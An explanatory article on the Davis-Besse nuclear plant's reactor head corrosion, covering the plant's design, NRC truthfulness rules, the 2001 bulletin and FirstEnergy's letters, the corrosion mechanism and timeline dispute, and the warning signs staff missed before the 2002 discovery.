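# Davis-Besse reactor head corrosion and the false statements to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

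## The plant, the regulator and the duty to report accurately

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power station on the shore of Lake Erie in Oak Harbor, Ohio, about 20 miles east of Toledo. In the autumn of 2001 its operator, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FirstEnergy), sent a series of letters to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants. The letters overstated how thoroughly the plant had inspected the reactor's steel lid, and they persuaded the NRC to let FirstEnergy put off another inspection until February 2002. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of the lid's steel, down to a thin lining. The lining had held, though it was not designed to contain the reactor's pressure. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a General Accounting Office (GAO) report to Congress, called this the most serious safety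 issue in the country's commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. FirstEnergy later agreed to pay $28 million in a deal that deferred its prosecution, and federal prosecutors won convictions against two of its employees.

### The reactor and its head

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor. Uranium fuel heats water inside a thick steel vessel, under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. Pipes carry this hot water, the coolant, to a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbines. The coolant then returns to the fuel. The parts that contain the coolant form the pressure boundary. A large enough hole in that boundary causes a loss-of-coolant accident, in which the coolant escapes and emergency systems have to replace it. If those systems fail, the fuel is likely to melt.

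The coolant contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going. Operators can slow the reaction by adding more boric acid or by lowering control rods into the core from above. Boric acid can corrode carbon steel, the material of the vessel and its lid. A thin lining of stainless steel, called cladding, resists the acid and covers the vessel's inner walls and the underside of the lid, but not the top of the lid.

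The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described the reactor head, or lid, in *United States v. Geisen* (NRC, 2010), an appeal by one of the plant's managers against his conviction. The head is a steel dome 6.5 inches thick. Sixty-nine nozzles, tubes about four inches across, pass through it and carry the control rod drives. A weld fixes each nozzle to the underside of the dome, and a bolted joint called a flange connects it to its drive above the head. Metal insulation covers the dome, leaving a gap that narrows to two inches at the top. To inspect the steel in that gap, a crew had to push a camera through one of 18 openings around the base, each five inches by seven. They could do this only with the reactor shut down, in practice during the refuelling outage every two years. Even then, the camera could not show the very top of the dome or the nozzles there.

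Coolant could reach the outside of the head by two routes. It could drip from a leaking flange above, or it could escape through a cracked nozzle or weld and seep up through the tight space between the nozzle and the surrounding steel. Either way, the water evaporates and leaves boric acid deposits. A dripping flange is mostly a maintenance problem, while a cracked nozzle is a breach of the pressure boundary. Davis-Besse had a history of leaking flanges, and a thick crust of old residue from above can hide a small fresh deposit from below. An inspector who saw boric acid on the head therefore could not tell from that alone which kind of leak the plant had.

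### How the NRC learned about a plant

When GAO wrote its report, the NRC had about 2,900 employees and oversaw 104 licensed reactors at 65 sites. It kept resident inspectors at every operating plant, and staff from its regional offices and headquarters also carried out inspections. There were still few inspectors for the amount of work, since a plant's own staff typically write several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention. The NRC concentrated on the equipment it considered most important to safety, which left some systems with little oversight. From 2000 it supplemented inspection results with performance indicators that the operators reported themselves, such as how often a reactor had an unplanned shutdown.

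The NRC could also question many operators at once, through generic letters or, for more urgent matters, bulletins. It used information notices to tell operators about problems. An operator had to answer a bulletin but did not have to carry out any inspection or repair it recommended. To require that, the NRC had to issue an order. By GAO's count, it had ordered an operating plant to shut down once in 28 years, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep on duty at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

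All this left the NRC dependent on what operators chose to tell it, and the agency and its auditors at GAO disagreed about how far that was an excuse. The NRC complained that GAO's draft did not acknowledge how heavily a regulator must rely on licensees for complete and accurate information. GAO added a passage on the licensees' duty to provide it, but also wrote that the NRC should not rely unduly on that duty. GAO's position is stronger, because the NRC can enforce the duty once it has discovered a false answer, but the duty does little to help anyone recognise a false answer when it arrives.

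### Three rules on truthfulness

The broadest of the rules is 10 CFR 50.9, a section of the NRC's regulations. NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires the information a licensee gives the Commission, and the records the NRC requires it to keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A second paragraph requires the licensee to volunteer information with significant implications for public health and safety within two working days of identifying it. A licensee breaks this second duty only by withholding information that it has itself identified as significant, so one that never works out what the deposits at its plant mean does not have to notify the NRC under that paragraph.

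An honest mistake on a material point violates the duty of accuracy, as a lie does. This principle is older than the regulation and comes from a dispute over a geological fault at the site of the North Anna plant in Virginia. The utility had failed to tell the NRC about the faulting. Both sides agreed that it had believed its statements and had not meant to deceive anyone, but the NRC still fined it $32,500. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the fine in *Virginia Electric & Power Company v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1978). It agreed that a utility could be liable without knowing that its statement was false, and that leaving out important information could count as a false statement. Information was material if a reasonable member of the NRC's staff should consider it in doing the job.

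The law at that time called every such lapse a "material false statement", which most people hear as an accusation of lying. In 1987 the Commission reserved the term for egregious cases, in a notice accompanying its secretary's memorandum *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987). It did so partly because people might withhold information for fear of the label. Ordinary errors would still violate the new rule, and the NRC could still impose its full range of sanctions for them.

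Intent therefore mattered more in setting the penalty than in deciding whether there was a violation. Under the 1987 scheme, a wrong statement reached the second-highest severity level if an official had made it with careless disregard for its accuracy, or if the truth would probably have led the NRC to take regulatory action, whatever the official's state of mind. Under the enforcement policy that the NRC applied in 2001, the agency would generally take no action against an operator that promptly found and corrected its own error before the agency relied on it. If the agency had already relied on the error, it would normally take some action even after a correction. The current NRC *Enforcement Policy* keeps this approach.

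Under a different provision, 10 CFR 50.54(f), the NRC may require a licensee to submit written statements under oath or affirmation, so that it can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Collection of Information Under Oath or Affirmation* says this usually happens when staff have spotted a potential problem at one or more plants and want to know whether it is serious enough for an order. The provision sets no test of intent. The NRC sent licensees its *Requirements for Oath or Affirmation* on 22 August 2001, while FirstEnergy was preparing its first answer on the reactor head. That notice says the oath is mainly meant to make the signer more aware of the legal obligation to tell the truth, and it describes the usual signer as a senior officer such as the site vice president. That officer will rarely have carried out the inspection personally,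 so the sworn statement relies on other people's work.

To convict someone under section 1001 of title 18, prosecutors must prove the person's state of mind, which the NRC does not have to do under section 50.9. According to U.S. Code's *Statements or entries generally* (2011), a person commits an offence by "knowingly and willfully" concealing a material fact by a trick, scheme or device, making a materially false statement, or using a document known to contain one, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum prison term in a case like this is five years. North Anna illustrates the difference between the two standards. In 1977 a Justice Department memorandum recommended against prosecuting the Virginia utility under section 1001 for the same silence for which the NRC had already fined it.

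### Oconee and Bulletin 2001-01

Engineers had known since the late 1980s that the nozzles, made of a nickel alloy called Alloy 600, could crack in hot coolant. In 1993 the NRC's staff concluded that the cracking posed no immediate danger. They expected the cracks to run mostly lengthwise. A lengthwise crack, they reasoned, would leak heavily before the nozzle failed, and someone on a routine inspection would see the residue before the head suffered significant damage.

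Oconee, a plant in South Carolina, was designed by Babcock and Wilcox, as Davis-Besse was. In February 2001 engineers there found boric acid at nine of the 69 nozzles on the head of unit 3. Each deposit was smaller than a cubic inch, but they could see them because the plant had cleaned the head during the previous outage. Further tests found 47 crack indications in the nine nozzles. The plant did not discover the more serious cracks until it was repairing two of the nozzles. Each had a crack that ran about 165 degrees around the tube, above the weld, and one of the two cracks had gone right through the wall. Ultrasonic tests had detected both cracks earlier, but the people reading the results had mistaken them for harmless surface crazing. EPRI, the utilities' research institute, later counted three nozzles with such cracks in unit 3 and one in unit 2.

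A crack's direction matters because one that runs around the tube can sever it. The pressure below would then force the nozzle out of the head, ejecting a control rod and letting coolant escape through the hole. The leak at Oconee also contradicted the 1993 claim that leaks would give ample warning, since it left less than about a tablespoon of residue.

The NRC responded on 3 August 2001 with Bulletin 2001-01, *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles* (2001), addressed to every operator of a pressurised water reactor. The staff sorted the plants with an industry model based on how long and how hot each reactor had run. Plants within five years of full-power operation from reaching Oconee 3's condition counted as highly susceptible, and Davis-Besse was one of them. The staff thought these plants needed a "qualified visual examination" of every nozzle.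 For an examination to qualify, the operator had to show that a crack through the wall of any nozzle at its plant would leave a deposit on the surface of the head, and neither insulation nor old deposits could be allowed to obscure the view. The staff added that a plant should assume a nozzle was leaking if it could not trace a deposit to another source.

Two of the bulletin's questions matter most for Davis-Besse. Under item 1.d, operators were to describe their head inspections over the previous four years, the findings, and any obstacles to seeing the bare metal. For Davis-Besse, this meant the inspections during the 1998 and 2000 outages. Under item 3.b(1), operators of highly susceptible plants who did not plan to inspect before 31 December 2001 were to explain why their plants would continue to meet the NRC's requirements until the inspection.

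Those requirements allowed no leakage through the wall of the pressure boundary, so an operator that wanted to wait needed grounds for believing that none of its nozzles leaked. While the reactor was running, the only direct evidence about the surface of the head was in the records of earlier outages, and the case for waiting therefore depended on the operator's account of what it had found then.

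The bulletin required only a written response within 30 days, under oath, stating whether the operator would supply the requested information and when. An operator that declined had to propose an alternative and defend it. Later accounts sometimes overstate these requirements. The NRC's own *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), for instance, says the bulletin mandated inspections, which it did not. Among the highly susceptible plants, only Davis-Besse and unit 2 of the D.C. Cook plant did not submit plans to inspect by the end of the year.

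### Timeline

The main dates come from the Sixth Circuit, GAO and the NRC's digest.

- **1996 and 1998:** Plant staff found boric acid deposits on the reactor head during two successive refuelling outages and attributed them to leaking flanges.
- **April 2000:** In the next outage a crew washed the head with hot water but left deposits near the top.
- **February to April 2001:** Oconee's operator found cracks running around nozzles at two of its reactors.
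- **3 August 2001:** The NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01.
- **4 September 2001:** FirstEnergy sent its first answer. Further letters followed on 17 October, 30 October, 1 November and 30 November.
- **4 December 2001:** The NRC agreed that the plant could run until 16 February 2002.
- **16 February 2002:** Davis-Besse shut down for refuelling and inspection.
- **6 to 8 March 2002:** A repair to nozzle 3 went wrong, and workers discovered the cavity beside it.
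- **March 2004:** The NRC approved a restart after two years of repairs and closer oversight.
- **19 and 20 January 2006:** A grand jury's indictment of two plant employees and a contractor became public, and FirstEnergy entered its deferred prosecution agreement.
- **30 October 2007:** A jury convicted David Geisen, formerly the plant's manager of design basis engineering, on three counts and acquitted the contractor, Rodney Cook.
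- **15 July 2010:** The Sixth Circuit upheld Geisen's convictions.

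## How leaking coolant ate through the reactor head

The cavity began with cracks in nozzle 3, near the top of the dome. The NRC (2002) attributed the cracks to stress corrosion in its inspection team's report. In stress corrosion, hot water slowly cracks a susceptible metal that is under tension. The tension came from the welds around the nozzles, which shrank as they cooled when the head was built and kept pulling on the nozzle tubes. The manufacturer had heat-treated the tubes at 1,600 to 1,700°F, which can leave the alloy more prone to cracking than the usual 1,850 to 1,950°F. Davis-Besse also ran at 605°F, about three degrees hotter than its sister plants. Four of its five cracked nozzles came from a single batch of metal, and nozzles from that batch had also cracked at Oconee.

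### From a crack to a cavity

Two of the cracks in nozzle 3 ran lengthwise, went all the way through the tube wall and extended past the weld, so coolant could escape into the narrow gap around the tube. One prediction for such a leak was 0.025 gallon a minute, or 36 gallons a day. Because the pressure is far lower outside the vessel than inside, most of the escaping water flashes to steam and leaves its boric acid behind as white crystals that look like popcorn.

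Serious corrosion starts when most of the leaked coolant's water has evaporated but some remains, because its boric acid is then both concentrated and wet. Dry crystals do little harm to the hot steel, and neither does the coolant itself, because its acid is so dilute. Above 365°F, boric acid can turn into a thick fluid that still holds 8 to 14 percent water, settles into the space beneath it and can be highly corrosive. A very small leak boils dry too soon to keep the acid wet, but a larger one cools the steel as it evaporates and keeps the underside of the deposits wet. The acid then dissolves the head's steel beneath a crust that hides the damage, until it reaches the cladding.

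The acid's corrosion rate depends heavily on temperature. In a 1988 letter to plant operators, the NRC gave rates of up to 0.019 inch a year at 500°F and up to 4.8 inches a year at lower temperatures. Acid would take about 350 years to get through 6.6 inches of steel at the first rate and less than a year and a half at the second.

### Why experts expected to see the leak first

The 1993 view that someone would notice a leak before the head suffered much damage was based on a calculation by the owners of Babcock and Wilcox plants. They took their corrosion rate from a test on a mock-up of a different component, a heater sleeve, in which the acid had removed at most 1.07 cubic inches of steel a year. They concluded that, at that rate, a head with a leaking nozzle would remain strong enough to meet the engineering code for at least six years. That would have given crews roughly three refuelling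 outages in which to find the deposits.

According to a note the NRC's inspectors found in the report of that same test, 1.07 cubic inches a year might be too low for some cases, because the loss would probably increase as the hole deepened and the acid wetted more steel. The cavity at Davis-Besse eventually measured about 195 cubic inches. That averages about 49 cubic inches a year over four years, about 45 times the rate the owners had assumed.

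In November 2001, the same month FirstEnergy sent the NRC two of its letters, EPRI documented an experiment that matched the shape, temperature and leak rate of a cracked nozzle much more closely than earlier tests had. The steel corroded at up to 2.37 inches a year, fastest where the acid entered the gap.

The 1993 argument also depended on crews keeping the head clean enough to recognise a new deposit. After Oconee, attention had moved to cracks running around a nozzle. Davis-Besse had one such crack, which extended about halfway through the wall of nozzle 2, but the cavity formed beside lengthwise cracks, which experts had considered less dangerous.

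### The discovery

After the shutdown on 16 February 2002, FirstEnergy examined all 69 nozzles with ultrasound from below the head. On 27 February it told the NRC that nozzles 1, 2 and 3 had cracks right through the wall. It decided to repair those three and two others with shallower cracks.

Work on nozzle 3 began on 5 March. The crew expanded the tube against the surrounding steel, then machined away its lower part from the bottom up. After the tool passed the weld, it unexpectedly rotated 15 degrees. The crew stopped and withdrew it, and found that the nozzle had tilted against the flange of the neighbouring nozzle, even though several inches of solid steel should have held it upright.

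Other workers were already using hot water under high pressure to dissolve the roughly 900 pounds of deposits on top of the head. The layer around 12 nozzles near the centre was several inches thick, and a camera could not get through. After clearing it, the workers saw a cavity on the downhill side of nozzle 3, extending towards nozzle 11. They also found a much smaller cavity behind nozzle 2, less than two inches wide and about a quarter of an inch deep.

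The ultrasonic examination had found the cracks in nozzle 3 but not the cavity beside it. The tilting nozzle was the first clear sign that the head had lost steel, though the cleaning would probably have exposed the damage within days.

Accounts differ on the date of the discovery because it took several days. The inspection team reported that FirstEnergy notified the NRC of damage on 6 March. GAO dated the discovery to 7 March, and according to the NRC's later digest, workers finished the cleaning and saw the whole cavity on 8 March.

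The descriptions of the cavity's size are also compatible. GAO compared it to a pineapple, and NRC staff compared it to a football. The inspection team first measured it at 5 to 7 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide. A laboratory that later examined the piece removed from the head measured about 8 inches by 4. The sides sloped inwards, so the hole was larger at the top. The team put the damaged area at 30 square inches, which is close to the average cross-section of a 195-cubic-inch hole in steel 6.63 inches thick. About 16.5 square inches of cladding was bare at the bottom.

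That cladding was between 0.24 and 0.38 inch thick. GAO's figure of "less than one-third of an inch" fits the thinner parts, and the NRC digest's three-eighths of an inch is the nominal thickness.

### How fast the steel dissolved

The NRC's inspection team concluded that the corrosion had been under way for at least four years. It relied on corrosion products on the head and elsewhere in the building, including in clogged air filters. If the acid took four years to get through 6.6 inches of steel, it advanced on average by

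6.6 inches ÷ 4 years = 1.65 inches a year.

A 1987 study had reported corrosion of up to 4 inches a year. The average rate at Davis-Besse was about 40 percent of that maximum, which engineers had known about for more than a decade. On these figures, the acid did not corrode the head unusually fast, but it had a long time to work.

FirstEnergy's investigators made a similar estimate in 2002, and the company's president, Hagan, later repeated it to the NRC in *Response to Demand for Information* (2007). The investigators measured along the cavity's longest dimension, about 8 inches, and got an average of 2 inches a year. If the rate had risen steadily from zero, it would have reached 4 inches a year by the end. They thought the crack had started around 1990, give or take three years, and had gone through the wall between 1994 and 1996. They also admitted that any detailed account of how the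 damage progressed would be speculative, because deposits had covered the area throughout.

An average rate gives little information about how the corrosion progressed, because steel loss that starts slowly and accelerates can produce the same hole as steady corrosion. Five years later, this difference led to a dispute over whether anyone could have found the damage in time.

### How close the cladding came to failing

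With the steel gone, the cladding alone held back water at 2,165 pounds per square inch (psi). The pressure had pushed the cladding up by about an eighth of an inch, and the cladding had also cracked. *Update on Structural Integrity Assessment of Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head* (Thadani, 2004), a memorandum from the NRC's research office, described a network of cracks about two inches long. The deepest reached 0.1 inch, or 40 percent of the way through.

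The NRC's first estimate of the failure pressure was based only on the metal's strength. To check it, Oak Ridge National Laboratory pressurised 11 discs cut from the vessel of a cancelled plant. In each disc, the laboratory had machined away the thick steel to leave a six-inch circle of cladding. Three discs had no cracks, and the other eight had artificial cracks of varying depth. The tests showed that cracked cladding fails by tearing, so its toughness mattered as well as its strength. The NRC replaced its failure model, measured the toughness of the actual Davis-Besse cladding and built a computer model of the real cavity.

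The estimated failure pressure depended on how the analysts represented the network of cracks. If they treated it as one crack two inches long and 0.1 inch deep, the cladding would most probably have failed at about 3,000 psi, or 1.4 times the operating pressure. If they counted only the longest continuous crack, at its average depth, the estimate rose to 5,250 psi. Thadani preferred the more pessimistic approach, which follows the usual engineering code for several cracks close together. Even that left some margin at 2,500 psi, the pressure at which the relief valves would open. The cracks themselves showed no sign of having begun to tear, and three outside reviewers saw nothing in them to suggest that failure had been imminent on 16 February.

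Thadani estimated that the cladding would have lasted another 2 to 13 months of operation (5th to 95th percentile), with a median of 5. The estimated chance of failure within two months was therefore about one in twenty. Nobody had measured how fast the cavity and the cracks in the cladding were growing, so the analysts used expert opinion. They also assumed that the cavity was still growing, which they could not confirm.

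When the NRC (2004) released the memorandum, it told the press that the reactor would probably have run safely for "several months", at least to the end of its planned operating cycle. That is a reasonable conclusion for the few weeks to the end of March, when FirstEnergy had originally wanted to shut down, but it offers little reassurance about a full cycle. If a crew had again left the central deposits in place and restarted the reactor, nobody would have looked at the head for another two years.

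Oak Ridge later completed four reports on the tests and the structural analysis, and Kirk passed them on within the NRC in *Reports Detailing Structural Analysis of Corrosion Wastage at Davis Besse*. Resilience's news article *$600M Damage to Ohio Nuclear Reactor* reported that the NRC later raised the upper end of the estimate to 22 months, leaving the lower end at 2 months. Even 22 months is less than the two years between refuelling outages.

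### Exponent's theory of a late, fast cavity

FirstEnergy had claimed $200 million from its insurer for the damage, according to the Toledo Blade (2007). The policy covered only a sudden event that was "unexpected and unforeseeable", not ordinary wear and tear. It was hard to present four years of corrosion beneath a visible crust as such an event. FirstEnergy hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, for the arbitration, and Exponent reported in December 2006.

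Powers (2007), a FirstEnergy engineering director, sent the NRC the chapters containing Exponent's main argument, *Davis-Besse; Exponent Report Sections 2 and 10*. Exponent had evidence that the 2002 investigators lacked. Argonne National Laboratory had tested metal from nozzle 3 and found that cracks grew in it three to four times as fast as the industry's standard curve predicted. Examination of the removed section had also revealed a large crack in the weld, which nobody had known about until 2003.

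Exponent used these findings and a computer model of the escaping fluid to reconstruct a much shorter timeline. In this account, the nozzle crack reached the top of the weld in the spring of 1999. During the refuelling outage of April 2000, it was leaking only about 0.0004 gallon a minute and had left no more than a cubic inch of boric acid. By October 2001 the leak had grown fiftyfold to 0.02 gallon a minute (Exponent wrote 500-fold, but its figures give 50). The cavity was then growing down towards the crack, and about an inch of steel was left above the cladding.

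Then the cavity exposed the crack in the weld, and the leak jumped to 0.16 gallon a minute. The jet of coolant was fast enough to cut steel mechanically, and the leak now supplied enough water to keep the molten acid wet up to the surface of the head. Exponent concluded that most of the cavity formed from October or November 2001 to February 2002. In the most extreme case, that growth might have taken only a few weeks.

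In a December 2002 risk assessment, which Exponent quoted, NRC staff had already thought it prudent to consider corrosion of about 7 inches a year in the last stages, perhaps beginning in the second half of the final operating cycle. But the staff were describing only the end of the process, so the leak could still have begun years earlier.

### The NRC's demand for an explanation

FirstEnergy gave the report to its insurer on 18 December 2006 but did not tell the NRC about it. In February 2007 the insurer wrote to FirstEnergy that if a head could lose so much steel in less than one operating cycle, the NRC's inspection rules might be inadequate. FirstEnergy then informed the NRC's resident inspector, and sent the NRC the report in March.

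On 2 May FirstEnergy told the NRC that Exponent's conclusions gave "a more accurate representation of the timing". This contradicted the explanation the NRC had relied on when it let the plant restart. Twelve days later the NRC issued a formal demand for information, which FirstEnergy had to answer under oath within 30 days. NRC's *In the Matter of First Energy Nuclear Operating Company* (2007) compared an account in which the cavity might have formed in as little as four months with one in which a leak had gone undetected for more than four years. FirstEnergy had to explain the differences and why it had not reported them sooner. The NRC would then decide whether to take action against the company's licences.

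In his sworn reply of 13 June, Hagan returned to the company's original explanation. He wrote that Exponent's work was useful for understanding how the cavity might have grown in its final stages, but that the 2002 investigation gave a better date for the start of the leak. He accepted that FirstEnergy should have told the NRC about the report earlier, but denied that any regulation had required it to. By then the NRC had concluded that inspections under its newer rules would catch the cracks in time even if Exponent was right.

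FirstEnergy had given its insurer a short timeline and its regulator a long one, and stood to benefit from each. The physical evidence favours an early leak. Deposits on the head increased between 1996 and 1998, although the plant had replaced the last of its old flange gaskets and found only one minor flange leak in 1998. Exponent attributed the increase to that leak and older residue, but the leaking flange was on nozzle 31, near the edge of the dome and downhill from the deposits at the top. Exponent also worked out its timeline from the model before checking whether the plant's records contradicted it. Its case for a rapid final stage is more convincing, because the weld had cracked and the plant's measured leakage rose in the autumn of 2001.

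### Whether an earlier inspection could have found the damage

According to the 2002 account, the leak was detectable from 1996 and serious corrosion had begun by about 1998. A crew that cleaned the whole head and inspected the bare steel would have found signs of the leak before the April 2000 outage, and the plant could have repaired the nozzle before much of the head corroded away.

Exponent argued that no available method could have found a significant cavity in April 2000 because none existed then. It claimed that even on a clean head, a camera would have missed the slight widening of the gap around the nozzle, and that old residue from the flanges would have hidden the cubic inch of new deposit. The claim about the deposit depends on the head having been dirty, since engineers had seen deposits just as small on Oconee's clean head.

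Inspections could also look for the cracks themselves. Hagan disclosed that a draft of Exponent's report said the kind of inspections the NRC ordered after 2002 would have found the cracks in 2000, and that the plant would then have repaired them, preventing the cavity. Exponent dropped the passage when it condensed that part of the report.

The two accounts hardly differ on the inspection that FirstEnergy postponed in late 2001. Exponent's figures show that by October 2001 the crack extended 1.1 inches above the weld and acid had eaten through most of the steel beside it. Exponent's timeline makes FirstEnergy look less culpable for the 2000 inspection, but it places much of the damage in the months when FirstEnergy was asking the NRC for more time.

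## Warning signs that the plant and its inspectors did not act on

Davis-Besse restarted after its 1996, 1998 and 2000 outages without anyone having inspected a clean reactor head. A plant procedure dating from 1989 required staff to remove boric acid deposits and check the steel beneath for corrosion, but in each outage crews removed only some of the deposits and left others near the top of the dome. The fullest account of why this happened is the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* of September 2002. The task force watched the inspection videotapes, interviewed staff and read the plant's condition reports (internal records of problems that needed correction).

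### The head at each outage

Prasoon Goyal, the engineer who oversaw the 1996 inspection, had only an hour for it because of the radiation. He watched a monitor while two technicians moved a camera on a pole across the head. The nozzles were not numbered, so he worked out the camera's position from the numbered studs around the edge. He estimated that he saw 50 to 60 percent of the surface. The camera showed patches of white, brown and rust-coloured deposit, including a rusty one at nozzle 67, near the edge. The crew vacuumed the head but could not clear the deposits near the centre.

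Goyal wrote in his condition report that the remaining boric acid made it hard to tell a leaking flange from a cracked nozzle. Managers accepted his assessment and commented that nozzle cracking was "of course a significant issue", though not very likely at present. The report stayed open for nearly three years before staff closed it, partly because they assumed that dry boric acid would not corrode the head. Their corrosion evaluation had concentrated on nozzle 67 and left out the part of the head that nobody had been able to see.

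In 1998 another engineer, Peter Mainhardt, supervised the inspection. By then an uneven layer of boric acid, with some large lumps, covered most of the head, and more of it was reddish brown than in 1996. On the tape made before cleaning, the camera seems to point more at the insulation above than at the steel, and it never shows the centre of the head. Goyal signed the condition report, according to the Sixth Circuit. It recorded that the crew had cleaned the head "as best as we can", and staff cited the 1996 report to justify leaving the rest.

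By April 2000 boric acid had run out through the openings at the base of the head and hardened on the rim below, in places an inch and a half thick. Staff estimated there were 15 gallons of it. It was red and brown and looked like lava. On the videotape, the people inspecting the head talk about "mountains" of boron. The camera got stuck in the deposits, which completely blocked five of the 18 openings and had to be broken up with crowbars. An engineer who started a corrosion checklist on 6 April recommended a detailed inspection because there was leakage that had not been there in 1998, but nobody completed the checklist.

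### How leaking flanges came to explain everything

Staff blamed leaking flanges for the boric acid on the reactor head in all three outages. This was a sensible first guess, since crews had found 22 leaking flanges in 1990 and more in every outage up to 1994. But the plant finished fitting better gaskets in 1996, and crews found no leaking flanges that year. Staff decided that the acid came from earlier years. In 1998, when there was more of it, they took its brown colour as a sign of age.

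The rust colour of the deposits should have worried plant staff and inspectors. The flanges and their bolts are stainless steel, so a leaking flange normally leaves white or pale deposits. The plant's own boric acid procedure identified a rust colour as a sign of corrosion.

Some flanges were leaking in 2000. Staff counted five and attributed most of the deposits to the one on nozzle 31, which they had left unrepaired in 1998 although the contractor Framatome advised machining it. Four of the five showed clear signs of a leak. The fifth, above nozzle 3, where the cavity was later found, had boric acid underneath but none on its vertical surfaces. This pattern would be expected if the leak came from below, but staff concluded from it that there was a "high probability" that the drive at the flange was leaking.

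Plant staff gave the NRC's inspection team other reasons in 2002 for leaving deposits in place. An industry analysis had predicted that nozzles near the edge would crack before those at the centre. Davis-Besse was also several years younger than Oconee, where they expected serious cracking to appear first. They also believed that boric acid would stay dry on such hot steel and do little damage.

An earlier incident at Davis-Besse should have alerted staff to the danger of boric acid corrosion. In 1998 boric acid from a leaking valve elsewhere in the coolant system corroded three steel nuts, dissolving one completely and 93 percent of another. The NRC cited the plant for a violation in August 1999, and FirstEnergy gave some of its staff an hour's training on boric acid corrosion. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer presented lessons from the incident at an industry workshop, including that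 staff had failed to recognise red or brown deposits as a sign of major metal loss. The final slide read "May your boric acid always be white!" The plant had restarted a year earlier with red and brown deposits still on its reactor head.

### Leakage, fouled coolers and rust

Evidence also appeared elsewhere in the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. Operators regularly calculate unidentified leakage, the coolant loss they cannot account for. At Davis-Besse it had been about 0.06 gallon a minute or less since 1995, but it began to climb in 1998 and reached 0.8 in 1999.

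Most of the increase in leakage had a known cause. In October 1998 the plant had altered the piping around the relief valves on the pressuriser, the tank that controls the coolant's pressure. Any steam that seeped past the valves now escaped into the building instead of going to a collecting tank. The plant shut down to restore the piping in May 1999, and leakage fell, but only to between 0.15 and 0.25 gallon a minute, at least two and a half times the old rate.

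A leak of 0.025 gallon a minute, the rate later predicted for nozzle 3, would explain only a small part of the difference. The NRC's inspection team thought the leakage figures varied too much to reveal a cracked nozzle by themselves. The figures were more informative when considered with what was happening to the building's air coolers and radiation monitors.

The containment air coolers condense moisture from the air, and boric acid from a coolant leak collects on their fins. Crews had to clean them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. Staff blamed the relief valves for the 17 cleanings before the May 1999 repair, but those valves released steam from the top of the pressuriser, and steam carries much less boron than liquid coolant. After the repair, staff blamed the flanges, even though they had inspected them during the May 1999 shutdown and found no leaks. In earlier years the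 flanges had leaked far more without fouling the coolers.

In 1992, acid leaked from a joint on the reactor head's vent line. Staff expected negligible corrosion and kept the plant running until the next outage. An NRC inspector later recalled that the acid had eaten away an inch and an eighth of steel.

By 2000, cleaning the coolers had become routine. As soon as a crew finished, the engineer responsible for the coolers would start the paperwork for the next cleaning.

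The radiation monitors, which help detect coolant leaks, draw air through filters that staff normally changed once a month. Boric acid began clogging the filters in late 1998, and by November 1999 some lasted only a day or two. Brownish material had begun to appear on them in May 1999. That November an outside laboratory identified it as iron oxide. The particles were so fine that the laboratory thought they had probably come from a very small steam leak rather than from general rusting of bare metal in the building.

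FirstEnergy mostly tried to reduce the clogging of the monitors' filters. It installed portable air filters in the building and moved the monitors' sampling points to places where the filters lasted longer. It also asked the NRC to relax the rule on how many monitors had to be working. The NRC agreed on 16 November 1999, the same month the laboratory reported its results. The NRC's task force found that the agency's project manager for the plant had not known how unreliable boric acid and rust had made the monitors. None of the staff who wrote condition reports about the clogged filters suggested that the monitors might be detecting a real leak from the pressure boundary. They planned a thorough search for the source during the April 2000 outage, but apparently carried out only the usual inspections.

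### The access openings that the plant kept deferring

In March 1990 plant staff proposed cutting larger openings in the structure around the head so crews could reach the centre. The plant cancelled the project in September 1992, reasoning that better cameras had made it unnecessary and that recent cleaning had gone well.

In May 1994, an engineer revived the proposal for larger openings, pointing out that crews could clean only the lower third of the head with scrapers and brushes and that video inspections did not cover the whole surface. Davis-Besse and one reactor in Arkansas were the only plants designed by Babcock and Wilcox that still lacked the larger openings. The plant approved the change in July 1994 but did not fund it.

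Committees at the plant deferred the work at least 11 times. They argued that safety did not require it and that not every similar plant had done it. In November 1998 they scheduled it for the 2002 outage, then postponed it to the next outage to help meet spending targets for 2001 and 2002. The task force concluded that cost was the main reason for the delay.

The plant's official response to Goyal's 1996 condition report was to install the openings, and the 1998 report referred back to the one from 1996. Because the project was deferred and unfunded, the plant had no remedy in either outage for the deposits that crews could not reach.

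### The hold on restart in 2000

Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of inspecting and cleaning the head in 2000, wrote in a condition report that the head should be "free of boron deposits" for an adequate inspection of the nozzles. He then placed a formal hold on the head, which required the plant to deal with the deposits before it restarted. David Geisen, the manager of design basis engineering, removed the hold. According to the Sixth Circuit, Geisen stated that all the deposits would be gone before the restart.

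The work order for the cleaning set a lower standard, requiring the crew to wash the head with hot water only until "most" of the deposits had gone. The crew washed the head on 28 April. After the first day, somebody removed the equipment without consulting the engineer leading the work, and the head went back to the reactor that same day, as scheduled. One manager later told the task force that the schedule had influenced the decision not to clean the head completely.

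The videotape made after the cleaning shows a thick layer of red and brown deposits around the central nozzles. In some places the deposits filled the gap between the steel and the insulation. The task force found no evidence that anyone then checked the steel at the centre for corrosion.

The plant nevertheless recorded the job as a success, completed "without deviations" according to the work order. On 29 April the staff newsletter announced that the head had been "successfully cleaned" for the first time in the plant's history. Quality auditors, who had relied on a condition report and had not looked at the head or the tapes, praised the engineers for their persistence. At least one concern was raised about the extent of the cleaning, but the plant's ombudsman apparently never processed it.

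This episode is hard to explain by ignorance of the danger, because Siemaszko knew why the head had to be clean and had used a procedure that could delay the restart. Geisen gave up that safeguard in return for work that the crew had not yet done.

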